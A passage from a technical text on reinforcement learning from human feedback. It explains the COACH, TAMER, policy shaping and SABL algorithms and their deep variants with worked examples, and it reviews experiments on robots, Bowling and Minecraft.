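where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The formula favours actions with high action values. Since the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, raising some must lower others, and their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting the same amount from every action value in a state therefore leaves the result unchanged. Subtracting V(s) turns the action values into advantages.

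An agent cannot try every action at once, so it uses the one it took. If the trainer responds with signal f, COACH changes θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a),

where α is again the step size. Dividing by π(s,a) stops common actions from gaining an edge merely because the agent takes them more often.

Suppose an agent in B chooses between left and right with a *softmax* policy. It keeps a preference θ for each direction, and the probability of going right is e^θ(right) / (e^θ(left) + e^θ(right)). Both preferences start at 0, so each direction has a probability of 0.5. If π is the probability of the chosen action, the gradient of π divided by π is 1 − π for that action's preference and −(1 − π) for the other. With α = 0.5, the agent steps right and the trainer presses "p", which gives a signal of +1. The preference for right rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the preference for left falls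 by 0.25. The probability of going right is now 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. A second "p" for the same action raises it to about 0.71, and a third to about 0.76.

COACH uses each signal to make an action more or less likely, whereas TAMER uses it as a target for the prediction to match. If the trainer goes silent, the COACH policy stays as it is. If the trainer keeps praising an action that is already the agent's most likely choice, each signal changes the policy less than the one before.

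If a trainer adds the same bonus to all feedback in a given state, the bonus cancels out on average, just as V(s) does. This matters because people tend to praise more than they criticise. But the bonus cancels only over many steps. If a trainer gives +1 to every action, the updates average to zero, but each +1 still makes the action the agent just took more likely, so the policy drifts at random.

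### Signals that arrive late

A robot that acts 30 times a second takes several more actions before a person can respond to the first. Real-time COACH, the version for such tasks, assumes a fixed delay of d steps and applies each feedback signal to what the agent was doing d steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 for a robot with 33-millisecond steps, a delay of about 0.2 seconds. Human delays range from about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so this setting covers only the fastest reactions.

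An *eligibility trace* handles the rest. It is a running record of recent actions, which the agent updates at every step by shrinking the old record and adding the latest entry:

e ← λe + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

A signal then changes θ by α × f × e, so it affects every action in the record. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record fades. With λ = 0.95 and steps of 33 milliseconds, an action from one second before the newest entry gets about a fifth as much credit as that entry. With λ = 0.9999, an action from a minute before gets more than 80 per cent as much. Real-time COACH keeps several traces at once and lets the trainer choose between them, for example with a separate button for a reward that should cover a long stretch of behaviour.

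TAMER divides one signal among recent steps so that the shares add up to 1. A trace credits each step without dividing the signal, so a single signal can reinforce a long sequence. It also makes the agent less myopic, because each action gets credit from signals that arrive after later actions. This does no harm if those signals are true advantages, since the later ones average out to zero, but if they are ordinary praise, a long trace brings back the praise loops that TAMER avoided by ignoring future feedback.

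### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

To see how much the interpretation of feedback matters, MacGlashan and colleagues compared three learners on a grid of eight squares by five. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other end of the same edge, while avoiding the six squares in between. A simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback:

- *Task feedback* was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden square and 0 otherwise.
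- *Action feedback* added +1 whenever the agent took a step that an optimal policy would take.
- *Improvement feedback* was the exact advantage of each action under the agent's current policy.

The first learner was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from rewards. The others were a simplified TAMER and a version of COACH without a lasting trace (λ = 0). The researchers ran each combination 99 times and ended any episode that took more than 1,000 steps.

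| Feedback | Q-learning | Simplified TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned best | Could fail to learn | Poor |
| Action | Did poorly because of praise loops | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Improvement | Struggled for most of training | Very poor at first, then mixed | Learned best |

Each learner did best with feedback that matched its assumptions, but COACH did better than the others with feedback that did not. With action feedback, it did nearly as well as TAMER. In a further test with λ = 0.9, it learned reasonable behaviour from task feedback, though more slowly than Q-learning. With improvement feedback, TAMER's median result caught up with COACH's after about ten episodes, but 29 per cent of TAMER's runs did not improve in 100 episodes. Q-learning still failed in 14 per cent of runs after 100 episodes.

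The failure rate for TAMER should be treated with some caution because it may partly reflect the simplified version used. TAMER itself moves its prediction towards each signal by correcting an error, while the simplified version adds a fraction of every signal to a running total. Early praise for a middling action would stay in that total until enough criticism cancelled it. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later tested a version of TAMER that did correct its error, on a ten-by-ten grid. That version also had difficulty with advantage feedback, so the simplification is probably not the whole explanation. But Q-learning did well there with all three kinds of feedback they tried, which suggests that rankings of these algorithms depend on the details of the task.

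In the 2017 test, a simulated trainer calculated the improvement feedback from the agent's internal probabilities, so no person could have given it. The test shows what COACH can do with ideal signals, but whether people provide anything similar remains open.

### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to drive forward, drive backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer held a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The +1 and −1 buttons used the trace with λ = 0.95, and the +4 button used the trace with λ = 0.9999.

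The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. In three of them it followed the ball, kept a set distance from it, or hid from it by backing off when it was near and turning away when it was far. In the fourth, it travelled back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. Working with one object at a time, the trainer taught the robot to approach the object and turn away once it was close. When both objects were present, the two habits combined into the full behaviour.

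For the fifth behaviour, driving to the cylinder, the trainer used lure training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. A single feedback of +4 reinforced the whole drive there, because the long trace still included the steps that had brought the robot to the cylinder. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

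Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time spent checking that it worked. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but not the other two. It could not learn from the lure because its credit window reached back only 0.8 seconds.

The two-minute figure depends on favourable conditions. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately gave larger signals for larger improvements and gradually reduced praise, in line with COACH's assumptions. The researchers presented the results as qualitative and did not test other trainers. They also built the robot's visual features by hand. The program picked out the colours of the two objects, recorded roughly where each appeared in the image, and used three levels of sensitivity to indicate distance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later introduced Deep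 COACH, which learned from raw images.

Like the Tetris features, these were not a behavioural prior, so the robot still learned what to do from scratch. It learned quickly partly because useful actions were easy to find. A policy that chooses evenly among five actions 30 times a second tries each about six times a second, so the trainer soon sees something to praise. A task that requires a long, precise sequence of actions before anything looks right would lack this advantage.

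### How praise can make TAMER forget

On the robot, TAMER also tended to lose behaviour it had already learned. After the trainer taught it how to respond to the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to TAMER treating a feedback signal as the correct value of its prediction, and built a case that consistently produced the problem.

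They wanted the robot to stay still whenever the ball was in view, and to drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay still by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and TAMER adds up such presses into one large signal. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. When the trainer rewarded this with a single press, the robot drove forward.

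Suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts a signal of 2.2 for staying and 2.0 for driving forward. The single press gives h = 1, so the error is 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. With α = 0.2, the prediction for staying falls by 0.24 to 1.96. Driving forward now has the higher prediction, so the robot switches to it. The trainer meant to encourage the robot, but the praise acted as a punishment because it was weaker than TAMER had predicted.

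This makes fading praise more harmful to TAMER than silence. A version of TAMER that ignores silence doesn't change its prediction for a good action when the trainer stops giving feedback, but lowers it when the trainer praises the action less strongly than before. In COACH, a positive signal for staying always makes staying more likely.

COACH's interpretation of feedback can also be wrong. A trainer who gives one press where they used to give five may mean that the latest action was worse than usual. TAMER would lower its estimate of that action, but COACH would still reinforce it because the feedback is positive. COACH's rule is right if people express disappointment with negative signals, and the dog experiment suggests that many do.

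### What COACH needs from its trainer

COACH is guaranteed to converge to a *local optimum* if the signals equal the advantage on average, or differ from it by the same amount for every action in a state. A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve. For example, a robot may learn to go the long way around an obstacle. If turning slightly towards the shorter side makes it hit the obstacle, every such change is criticised, and the robot never discovers the better route.

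A trainer also cannot see the agent's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues write that people would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exact advantages. In practice, trainers guess the policy by watching the agent act. If an agent has a 70 per cent chance of taking the right action and happens to take it five times in a row, a trainer may conclude that it has learned what to do and stop giving feedback. The policy then stays at 70 per cent until the trainer notices another mistake.

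Shah and colleagues identified a further problem with other kinds of feedback. COACH's update does not include the discount factor, so if a trainer reports the immediate reward at each step, COACH behaves as if γ were 1. In their example, going left from the starting state brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 and then 0. Left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH learns to go left regardless of γ.

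Their alternative, episodic COACH or E-COACH, multiplies a signal given t steps into an episode by γᵗ and lets it affect all the earlier steps equally. They proved that this version converges when the trainer reports immediate rewards, marks each action as right (1) or wrong (0), or reports advantages. Their abstract says the original COACH can behave sub-optimally in all three cases. However, in the body of the paper they accept that it should converge under advantage feedback, the kind it was designed for, so their criticism concerns trainers who give other kinds of feedback.

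E-COACH has its own drawbacks. For a robot with 33-millisecond steps and γ = 0.99, a signal given ten seconds into an episode would count for about 5 per cent as much as one given at the start. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also relies on summing praise over an endless run, so it does not cover tasks in which praise stops at the goal. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, stepping from C into G would earn 1, while pacing between C and B would be worth about 4.7. Knox and Stone found the same praise loop.

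### Signals as evidence about the right action

A signal can also be evidence about which action the trainer believes is correct. A "p" then makes one hypothesis about the right action more probable, rather than giving the agent a quantity to match or maximise. The agent must also allow for the trainer pressing the wrong key.

In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in *Policy Shaping*. They assume that each verdict is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" verdicts, the probability that it is a good action is

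C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, and two give about 0.94. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out to leave 0.5. The agent also learns from the task's own reward, and it multiplies the probabilities from the two sources to choose its actions. This makes the method less dependent on the trainer than TAMER or COACH, but someone has to write a reward function.

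Griffith and colleagues tested their method with a simulated trainer on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured the benefit of feedback over 300 games on a scale where learning without feedback scores 0 and the maximum possible is 1. With perfect feedback after every action, their method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. The best alternative, which treated feedback as a bonus when choosing actions, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When feedback followed half of the actions and was correct 80 per cent of the time, their method still did better in Frogger but did worse in Pac-Man, scoring 0.13 against 0.25.

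Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who judged recorded games. Their feedback helped the learner more than a simulated trainer's did. On one board, the average score over 1,000 games was 354 without feedback, 372 with the simulated trainer and 413 with people. The simulated trainer marked any departure from a single winning strategy as wrong, while people accepted several ways of winning. More generally, a simulated trainer that answers consistently can still be a worse teacher than a person.

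These people gave no feedback on about 30 per cent of the actions. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that the meaning of silence depends on the trainer. Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), uses three probabilities to describe a trainer: the probability of misjudging an action, of staying silent after an action that seems right, and of staying silent after one that seems wrong.

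A trainer might misjudge 5 per cent of actions and stay silent after 10 per cent of those that seem right and 90 per cent of those that seem wrong. The trainer would then be silent after 14 per cent of correct actions and 86 per cent of incorrect ones. If the agent has four possible actions and no idea which is right, silence after one of them lowers the probability that it is right from 25 per cent to about 5 per cent, whereas TAMER and COACH would learn nothing from that silence.

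Loftin and colleagues found that many people do teach this way. In two studies, volunteers taught a virtual dog to chase away rats. They used mostly rewards in 125 sessions, gave both rewards and punishments freely in 93, and relied mainly on punishment in only six. The volunteers included experienced dog trainers, who often learn to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. People recruited through Mechanical Turk to train the same dog gave both kinds of feedback in 151 sessions and mostly rewards in only 25.

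In the first volunteer study, 53 per cent of sessions with SABL reached completely correct behaviour, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two algorithms that treated feedback as a number and averaged it. SABL's lead may have come from counting only the last signal for each action, which lets a trainer correct a mistake. About 8.5 per cent of explicit signals in the volunteer studies were mistakes. The lead did not come from interpreting silence, because the researchers had set SABL to assume that silence was equally likely after right and wrong actions. In the second study, a version called I-SABL inferred each trainer's habits during training and reached completely correct behaviour in significantly fewer steps than SABL.

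The Pac-Man trainers' silence seemed to mean approval. Cederborg and colleagues found that the learner did better when it treated silence as approval, even when they had told the trainers that silence would count as criticism. But the play in the recorded games was better than random, so approving every action in them would also have helped the learner. The experiment therefore cannot establish what the trainers meant by silence.

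Both methods, like TAMER, assume that the trainer's standard stays fixed. If a trainer praises a middling action three times because it is an improvement, policy shaping with C = 0.8 becomes about 98 per cent sure that the action is right. When the trainer later starts to criticise the same action, policy shaping needs three criticisms to return to even odds. COACH treats this change in feedback as a normal part of teaching.

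### Signals as corrections

In all of these methods, the agent acts and the trainer then judges the action. A trainer who can see that a robot should have turned further left can only criticise its attempts until it finds the right angle. A correction such as "more to the left" points the agent towards an action it has not yet tried, so learning depends less on the agent finding good behaviour by chance.

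Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar developed an early method of this kind in 2015. It is also called COACH, for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, but is otherwise unrelated. The agent's action is a continuous quantity, such as a speed or an angle, which the trainer tells the agent to increase or decrease. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that the method learns the policy directly, without a value function, and also learns a second function that predicts the trainer's corrections. The size of that prediction determines how far each new correction moves the policy.

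The trainer gives only the direction of each correction, and the algorithm infers its size from the history of corrections. If the trainer keeps saying "more", the prediction approaches +1 and the policy changes in larger steps. Once the action is close to the right value, the trainer alternates between "more" and "less", the prediction falls towards 0, and the steps shrink.

*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy. The system learns to predict the direction and size of a correction, so it can keep correcting the agent in new situations without asking the trainer. These predictions guide an agent that also learns from the task's reward.

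With simulated trainers, an agent learning to play a simplified form of billiards needed five times as many right-or-wrong labels as corrections to achieve the same speed-up. A four-legged robot learning to walk to a goal without collisions needed almost ten times as many. In a final test, the researchers gave the corrections themselves, choosing each time between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They collected 500 corrections in less than 40 minutes, enough to train a policy in simulation that then guided a real robot through obstacle courses.

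Corrections were less useful when a policy needed large changes. Schiavi and colleagues moved a trained navigation policy to a very different environment, where it reached the goal 68 per cent of the time. The success rate fell to 65 per cent with corrections of up to 60 degrees, and to 61 per cent with corrections of up to 180 degrees. A simulated expert that could change the direction by up to 180 degrees reached 93 per cent, so better actions were available but the system had not learned to choose them. Corrections also only work when actions lie along a scale. A person can correct a steering angle by saying "more to the left", but has no equivalent instruction for choosing between two unrelated moves in a game.

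## Learning from raw images: Deep TAMER and Deep COACH

The TAMER and COACH agents depended on features that people designed for each task. Two later projects gave the agent the raw image instead. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) did this for a bowling game, and Dilip Arumugam and colleagues did it for two Minecraft tasks with an algorithm called Deep COACH.

### Why linear models fail on pixels

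A linear model can use the brightness of each pixel as a feature, but one pixel means little without the others. For example, a ball and a single pin on a tiny screen might each be at the top or bottom of a lane. Letting the ball roll on is good if the two are level and bad otherwise.

The model has four weights, one for each position of the ball and one for each position of the pin. It adds the ball-top and pin-top weights when both are at the top, and the ball-bottom and pin-bottom weights when both are at the bottom. Both sums should be positive, so the four weights must total more than zero. The two mismatched screens pair the same weights differently, and both of their sums should be negative, so the four weights must also total less than zero. No set of weights can satisfy both conditions, however much feedback the trainer gives.

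Researchers who applied linear learners to games for the Atari 2600 console dealt with this by designing better features. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which presents a standard set of these games for testing programs, describes the choice of features as the most important design issue for such learners. One basic set, described in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), divides the screen into 224 tiles and records which of 128 colours appear in each, giving 28,672 features. A larger set adds pairs of these features, so that one weight can stand for the combination of a ball in one place and a pin in another.

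A neural network can learn such combinations. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero, and later units combine the outputs. In the tiny bowling game, one unit could respond only when the ball and the pin are both at the top. But a network has many weights, and learning them takes a lot of data. Deep reinforcement learners typically needed tens of millions of video frames to learn an Atari game, while a trainer can press a key perhaps a thousand times in a session.

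### How Deep TAMER uses a signal

Deep TAMER still predicts the trainer's signal for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. When a signal h arrives, the program considers each recent step, in which the agent took action a in state s, and adjusts the network to reduce

w × (Ĥ(s,a) − h)².

The weight w is the step's share of the credit under TAMER's delay model. Warnell and colleagues treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely, although they give the lower limit as 0.28 in one place. The agent took about 20 steps a second, so the window covered about 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013.

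The original TAMER compares the signal with the weighted average of its predictions over the window, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately. Suppose two steps share the credit equally, their predictions are 2 and 0, and the trainer gives a signal of 1. The average prediction is already 1, so TAMER changes nothing, but Deep TAMER lowers the first prediction and raises the second. Warnell and colleagues expected this change to fit better with the idea that a signal applies to an individual action, but did not test it on its own.

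Each key press therefore labels dozens of steps that the trainer was not judging. Much of this error averages out over many signals. The prediction that minimises a weighted squared error is the weighted average of the labels, so Ĥ(s,a) moves towards the average signal that follows action a in state s within about four seconds. An action that regularly precedes praise ends up with a higher prediction than one that preceded it only once.

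The long window mattered because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen. Their signals usually came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that caused the result. In a small comparison, eight people trained agents that used a narrower delay distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, with an average delay of 0.56 seconds. These agents did worse. The narrower distribution gives about 0.6 per cent of the credit to moments more than two seconds before the signal, compared with about 53 per cent for the wider one.

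These trainers based their feedback on results they had already seen, whereas TAMER assumes that trainers judge actions by the results they expect. The program could still learn which actions were responsible, because the result in Bowling appears within four seconds.

Deep TAMER also reuses its feedback, whereas the original TAMER learned from each step only once. It stores every signal in a *feedback replay buffer*, along with the steps the signal might apply to. The program updates the network when a signal arrives and also every ten steps, using a random sample from the buffer. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 steps. A 15-minute session has about 18,000 steps, so the network received about 1,800 updates from stored feedback and 700 or more from new signals.

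### An encoder fitted before training

Even with a replay buffer, a thousand signals are few for a network that has to interpret images. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network in advance, as an *autoencoder*. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which approximately rebuilds the image from that list. Training uses only images, without human feedback or a score, and adjusts both parts to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

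The images came from a program that played Bowling at random. The encoder received the two most recent screens, each of 160 by 160 greyscale pixels, and reduced their 51,200 pixel values to 100 numbers. Warnell and colleagues then discarded the decoder and froze the encoder, so human feedback trained only a small network that took the 100 numbers as input. This network had two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions.

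| Part of the network | Weights | What determined them |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 76,035 | Images from random play |
| First layer of 16 units | 1,616 | Human feedback |
| Second layer of 16 units | 272 | Human feedback |
| Four outputs | 68 | Human feedback |

The last three rows add up to 1,956 weights, including one bias term per unit. About 97.5 per cent of the network's weights were set before the trainer gave any feedback. Trainers gave on the order of 1,000 signals in a session, or roughly one for every two weights in those three rows. The linear TAMER agent that Warnell and colleagues used for comparison had 204,800 weights, one for each combination of pixel and action, or about 200 for each signal.

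These ratios show how much the encoder reduced the trainer's task, but they do not set a strict limit on learning. Neural networks can often learn from fewer examples than they have weights, and each signal in Deep TAMER provides many labelled steps, though all with the same label. The linear agent had a further difficulty because the lane and background look almost the same on every screen. Praise for moving up on one screen therefore raises its prediction for moving up on nearly all of them.

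Freezing the encoder also risks leaving out information the agent needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a linear learner cannot recover information missing from its features, and the same is true of a network that receives 100 numbers from a frozen encoder. An autoencoder is trained to reduce the error over all pixels, and preserving a small object reduces that error very little. A ball that covers 16 of a screen's 25,600 pixels makes up only 0.06 per cent of the image. If the encoder had not preserved the ball's position, no amount of feedback could have taught the agent when to spin it. The agents' results suggest that the encoder kept enough information about the ball.

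### The Bowling experiment

In Atari Bowling, the player moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve up or down once on its way to the pins. The four actions are up, down, bowl and do nothing. Scoring follows ordinary ten-pin bowling, but without the extra balls after the tenth turn, so ten strikes earn the maximum score of 270.

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two games, which gave the researchers a measure of the trainer's skill. The trainers then spent ten minutes practising giving feedback and asking any questions they had, and fifteen minutes training a new agent. Nine people followed the same procedure with linear TAMER. Warnell and colleagues also ran two deep reinforcement learners, Double DQN and A3C, which learned from the game's score.

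On average, the Deep TAMER agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes. By the end of the session they had passed a professional game tester, and six of the nine had beaten their own trainers. Linear TAMER, Double DQN and A3C learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. The Deep TAMER agents also outscored the previous best method for the game, a version of DQN that learned from human demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues conclude that criticism can work better than demonstration when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge.

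Beating the professional is more impressive than beating the trainers, which is a modest achievement because their skill was measured over only two games each. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, put Deep TAMER's average score at about 180 and its highest at about 200.

Programs that learn from the score have since overtaken it. *Agent57* (2020) lists the scores of several strong Atari programs, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a faster learner called MEME.

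| Player | Average Bowling score | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 23 | None |
| Double DQN | 71 | Over 100 million frames |
| Human benchmark | 161 | – |
| Deep TAMER | About 180 | 15 minutes with a trainer |
| Agent57 | 34 | 1 billion frames |
| Agent57 | 240 | 90 billion frames |
| MEME | 262 | 200 million frames |

MEME's 200 million frames amount to about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. As in Tetris, learning from the score was slower but eventually produced a much better player.

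The source of Deep TAMER's advantage over linear TAMER is unclear because the two differed in several ways: Deep TAMER had an encoder, a nonlinear network, a different loss function and a different way of using stored feedback. Warnell and colleagues attribute linear TAMER's failure to its linear model, which is plausible, but they did not add the changes one at a time. Deep TAMER also had two advantages over Double DQN and A3C, a human trainer and an encoder already trained to compress the game's images, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

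### Why Bowling suits human feedback

Bowling requires few important decisions. A game has at most 20 balls, and the result of each depends on where the character stands and when and which way the ball curves. Atari games are deterministic, and each turn starts with the same ten pins, so a throw that works once is likely to work again.

A program learns much less from the score than a person does from watching the pins fall. Xiao and colleagues explain that when all the pins fall at once, the game withholds the points until the end of the next turn, then adds them to that turn's points. A program that learns from the score has to discover that some of those points belong to an earlier throw, whereas a trainer can give feedback by pressing a key as soon as the pins fall.

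Random play also covers the game well. It scores an average of 23 points, so an untrained agent will usually knock over some pins in its first game, and the trainer soon has something to praise. Because the whole game takes place on one lane, random play produces most of the images needed to train the encoder. In a game with many rooms, a random player might never leave the first, and the encoder would learn nothing about the others.

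Warnell and colleagues tested the method on only this game. They chose the encoder's structure and most other settings by intuition, because a systematic search would have required too many human training sessions.

### Tests by other researchers

Two later studies tested similar methods on Bowling, though neither repeated the original experiment exactly. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) was the larger, with 50 trainers. Its version of Deep TAMER chooses actions on a continuous scale, so it needs a second network that learns to produce the action with the highest predicted feedback. The agent learned from images through a small encoder, which the paper does not report pretraining.

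Their Bowling game was easier in one respect, because the agent made a single choice per roll (a starting position, a distance at which to steer and a direction) and received a score for each roll. After five minutes of training, Deep TAMER agents whose trainers were among the 15 best performers on a set of cognitive tests scored about ten points more than ordinary reinforcement learners. Deep TAMER also learned faster than the reinforcement learners in a maze where the agent had to find a treasure, and did about as well as they did in a game of hide-and-seek against a moving opponent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method has difficulty with more complex tasks. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) found little difference between methods even on this version of Bowling.

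These results make Deep TAMER look less impressive, but they do not show what caused the difference, because the later study changed the type of action, the length of training and the encoder at once.

Xiao and colleagues used the original Atari game. A person watched recordings of the agent's play and labelled actions and situations as good or bad, starting with 500 labels on random games and adding more during training. A network learned to predict these labels, and its predictions became a bonus on top of the game's score. The agents averaged 187 points over five runs. The network's image layers had the same design as DQN's, and Xiao and colleagues describe no autoencoder. Pretraining may therefore be unnecessary for playing Bowling well, at least when the agent can also learn from the score over a long period.

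The researchers also encountered a version of the praise loop, in which agents could get stuck early in training collecting predicted approval instead of playing. To discourage this, they added a penalty for staying in nearly the same situation.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues ran their experiments in a square Minecraft room, ten blocks wide, with a gold block in the middle. The agent received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels from its own viewpoint and could go forward, turn left or turn right. Its first task was to reach the gold block, and its second was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room.

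The patrol is an example of a task that is easier to judge than to describe with a reward function. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* explains, an obvious reward function would give points for reaching each corner and subtract points for crossing the middle. An agent that maximised it would stand in one corner and collect points. A trainer can instead criticise the agent when it stops.

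Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH begins with an autoencoder. Arumugam and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from random movement around the room, then kept the encoder and froze its weights. The encoder follows the design of a standard Atari network with smaller final layers. It has about 900,000 weights and reduces each image to 100 numbers. The part that learned from feedback had two layers of at most 30 units, or up to about 4,000 weights. The trainers gave fewer than 100 signals per task, so at its largest this part had more than 40 weights per signal, compared with about two in Deep TAMER.

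Deep COACH treats a signal as a judgement of improvement, as COACH does, and raises or lowers the probability of recent actions. It also stores feedback for reuse, in sequences of up to ten steps that each end with a signal. The eligibility trace fades quickly, and with λ = 0.35, an action three steps before the one the trainer is judging gets about 4 per cent as much credit. The policy has usually changed by the time the program reuses a sequence, so the program multiplies each step's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it.

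Two further choices help the agent respond to so few signals. The agent always takes its most probable action, and the training rule pushes the probabilities strongly towards being equal, a technique known as *entropy regularisation*. Suppose the probabilities of the three actions are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. One criticism of the first action can drop it to second place, so the trainer sees the agent's behaviour change at once. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same change would take many criticisms. Arumugam and colleagues wanted to avoid this delay because trainers who see no effect are likely to give up.

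Always taking the most probable action also makes it harder for a trainer to guess the policy, because the agent behaves the same way whether that action is slightly or much more probable than the others.

### Learning and forgetting

The trainers were two of the paper's authors. They compared Deep COACH with their own implementation of Deep TAMER and with ordinary COACH, which used a linear policy on the output of the same encoder. They ran five trials of the first task and three of the second. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes.

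After a few attempts, both deep methods reached the gold block reliably, but Deep TAMER needed many more signals before its behaviour began to change. Linear COACH sometimes reached the block and then failed on later attempts. It could also give one action such a high probability that no amount of criticism changed its behaviour.

In the patrol task, the Deep COACH agent learned to circle the room. The Deep TAMER agent also moved around the edge, but it often stopped and sometimes got stuck alternating between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the alternation to overlapping credit windows. If the agent turns left and then right within two seconds, feedback on one turn also affects the other, so the agent's preferred action can keep switching between them.

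Both deep agents sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH would occasionally cut across the middle of the room after a few updates from stored feedback, but it almost always recovered after a few more. In some Deep TAMER trials, the forgetting became irreversible. MacGlashan and colleagues had seen the original TAMER forget on a robot, because weaker praise lowered its predictions for good actions. The same thing may have happened here, but Arumugam and colleagues did not identify the cause. Storing feedback evidently did not prevent the forgetting, even though Deep TAMER kept every earlier signal and continued to learn from it.

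The comparison is only weak evidence that Deep COACH is the better algorithm. The trainers had designed one of the methods, and they tuned the settings for all the methods at length but informally. They left several hours between trials to reduce bias and did one warm-up run before each trial. They say they aimed to show the possible benefits of the approach and do not claim that most users would succeed with it. They left a study with inexperienced trainers to future work.

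They also slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainers time to react, so fifteen minutes of training covered about three minutes of ordinary play. The paper gives the rate as four actions a second in one place, but describes a step as lasting just over a second in another. The slower rate fits better with its report that training took hundreds of steps. A trainer working with a physical robot could not slow the environment in this way.

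### How much the encoder contributed

Both projects used a pretrained encoder in every deep agent they trained, so neither directly measured how much the encoder helped. The linear COACH agent provides some indirect evidence. It used the same encoder as Deep COACH and still failed, so the encoder was not enough on its own. But this agent also lacked stored feedback and entropy regularisation, either of which might have prevented it from getting stuck on one action.

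The closest direct test of the autoencoder used corrections instead of approval. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* describes agents that learned to drive from images while a simulated teacher told them which way to adjust their actions. Some agents also trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the images, while others learned only from the corrections. In a car-racing game, the agents without the autoencoder reached less than half the score of the others after 20 minutes. In a simulation of a small robot car, they eventually drove just as well but took about five times as long to learn.

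In a further test, ten people trained agents on both tasks. An encoder that learned to compress images during the training session did as well as one trained beforehand on recorded demonstrations. Skipping the demonstrations reduced total human time by about 45 per cent in the racing game and more than 80 per cent with the robot car.

Freezing the encoder also had some value in the racing game, where agents that never froze theirs began to lose their skill after ten minutes, apparently because the two learning goals interfered with each other. These findings may understate the value of an encoder for Deep TAMER and Deep COACH, because approval and disapproval give an agent less information than corrections do for learning to interpret images.

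### Pretraining for seeing but not for acting

The agents learned their behaviour from scratch, because neither encoder was a behavioural prior that made some actions more likely than others. Arumugam and colleagues used the same encoder for both of their tasks, and only the trainers' signals determined whether the agent walked to the middle of the room or around its edge.

The success of Deep TAMER and Deep COACH is evidence that human feedback can train a neural network without a behavioural prior. A few minutes of feedback were enough when the agent had a compact description of its images and only three or four actions. But in both games an untrained agent soon did something worth praising, so these experiments provide little evidence about tasks where useful behaviour is rare.

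*Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) describes three harder tasks for real robots, each requiring a long series of actions. The original TAMER completed none of them, while a system that started with ready-made skills learned all three from the same amount of feedback.

Arumugam and colleagues had already suggested such a remedy. They wrote that an agent could learn from demonstrations, where these are available, instead of from an autoencoder. It would then start with a reasonable policy, which the trainer could gradually improve with live feedback.

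## Feedback as a comparison: reward models trained from scratch

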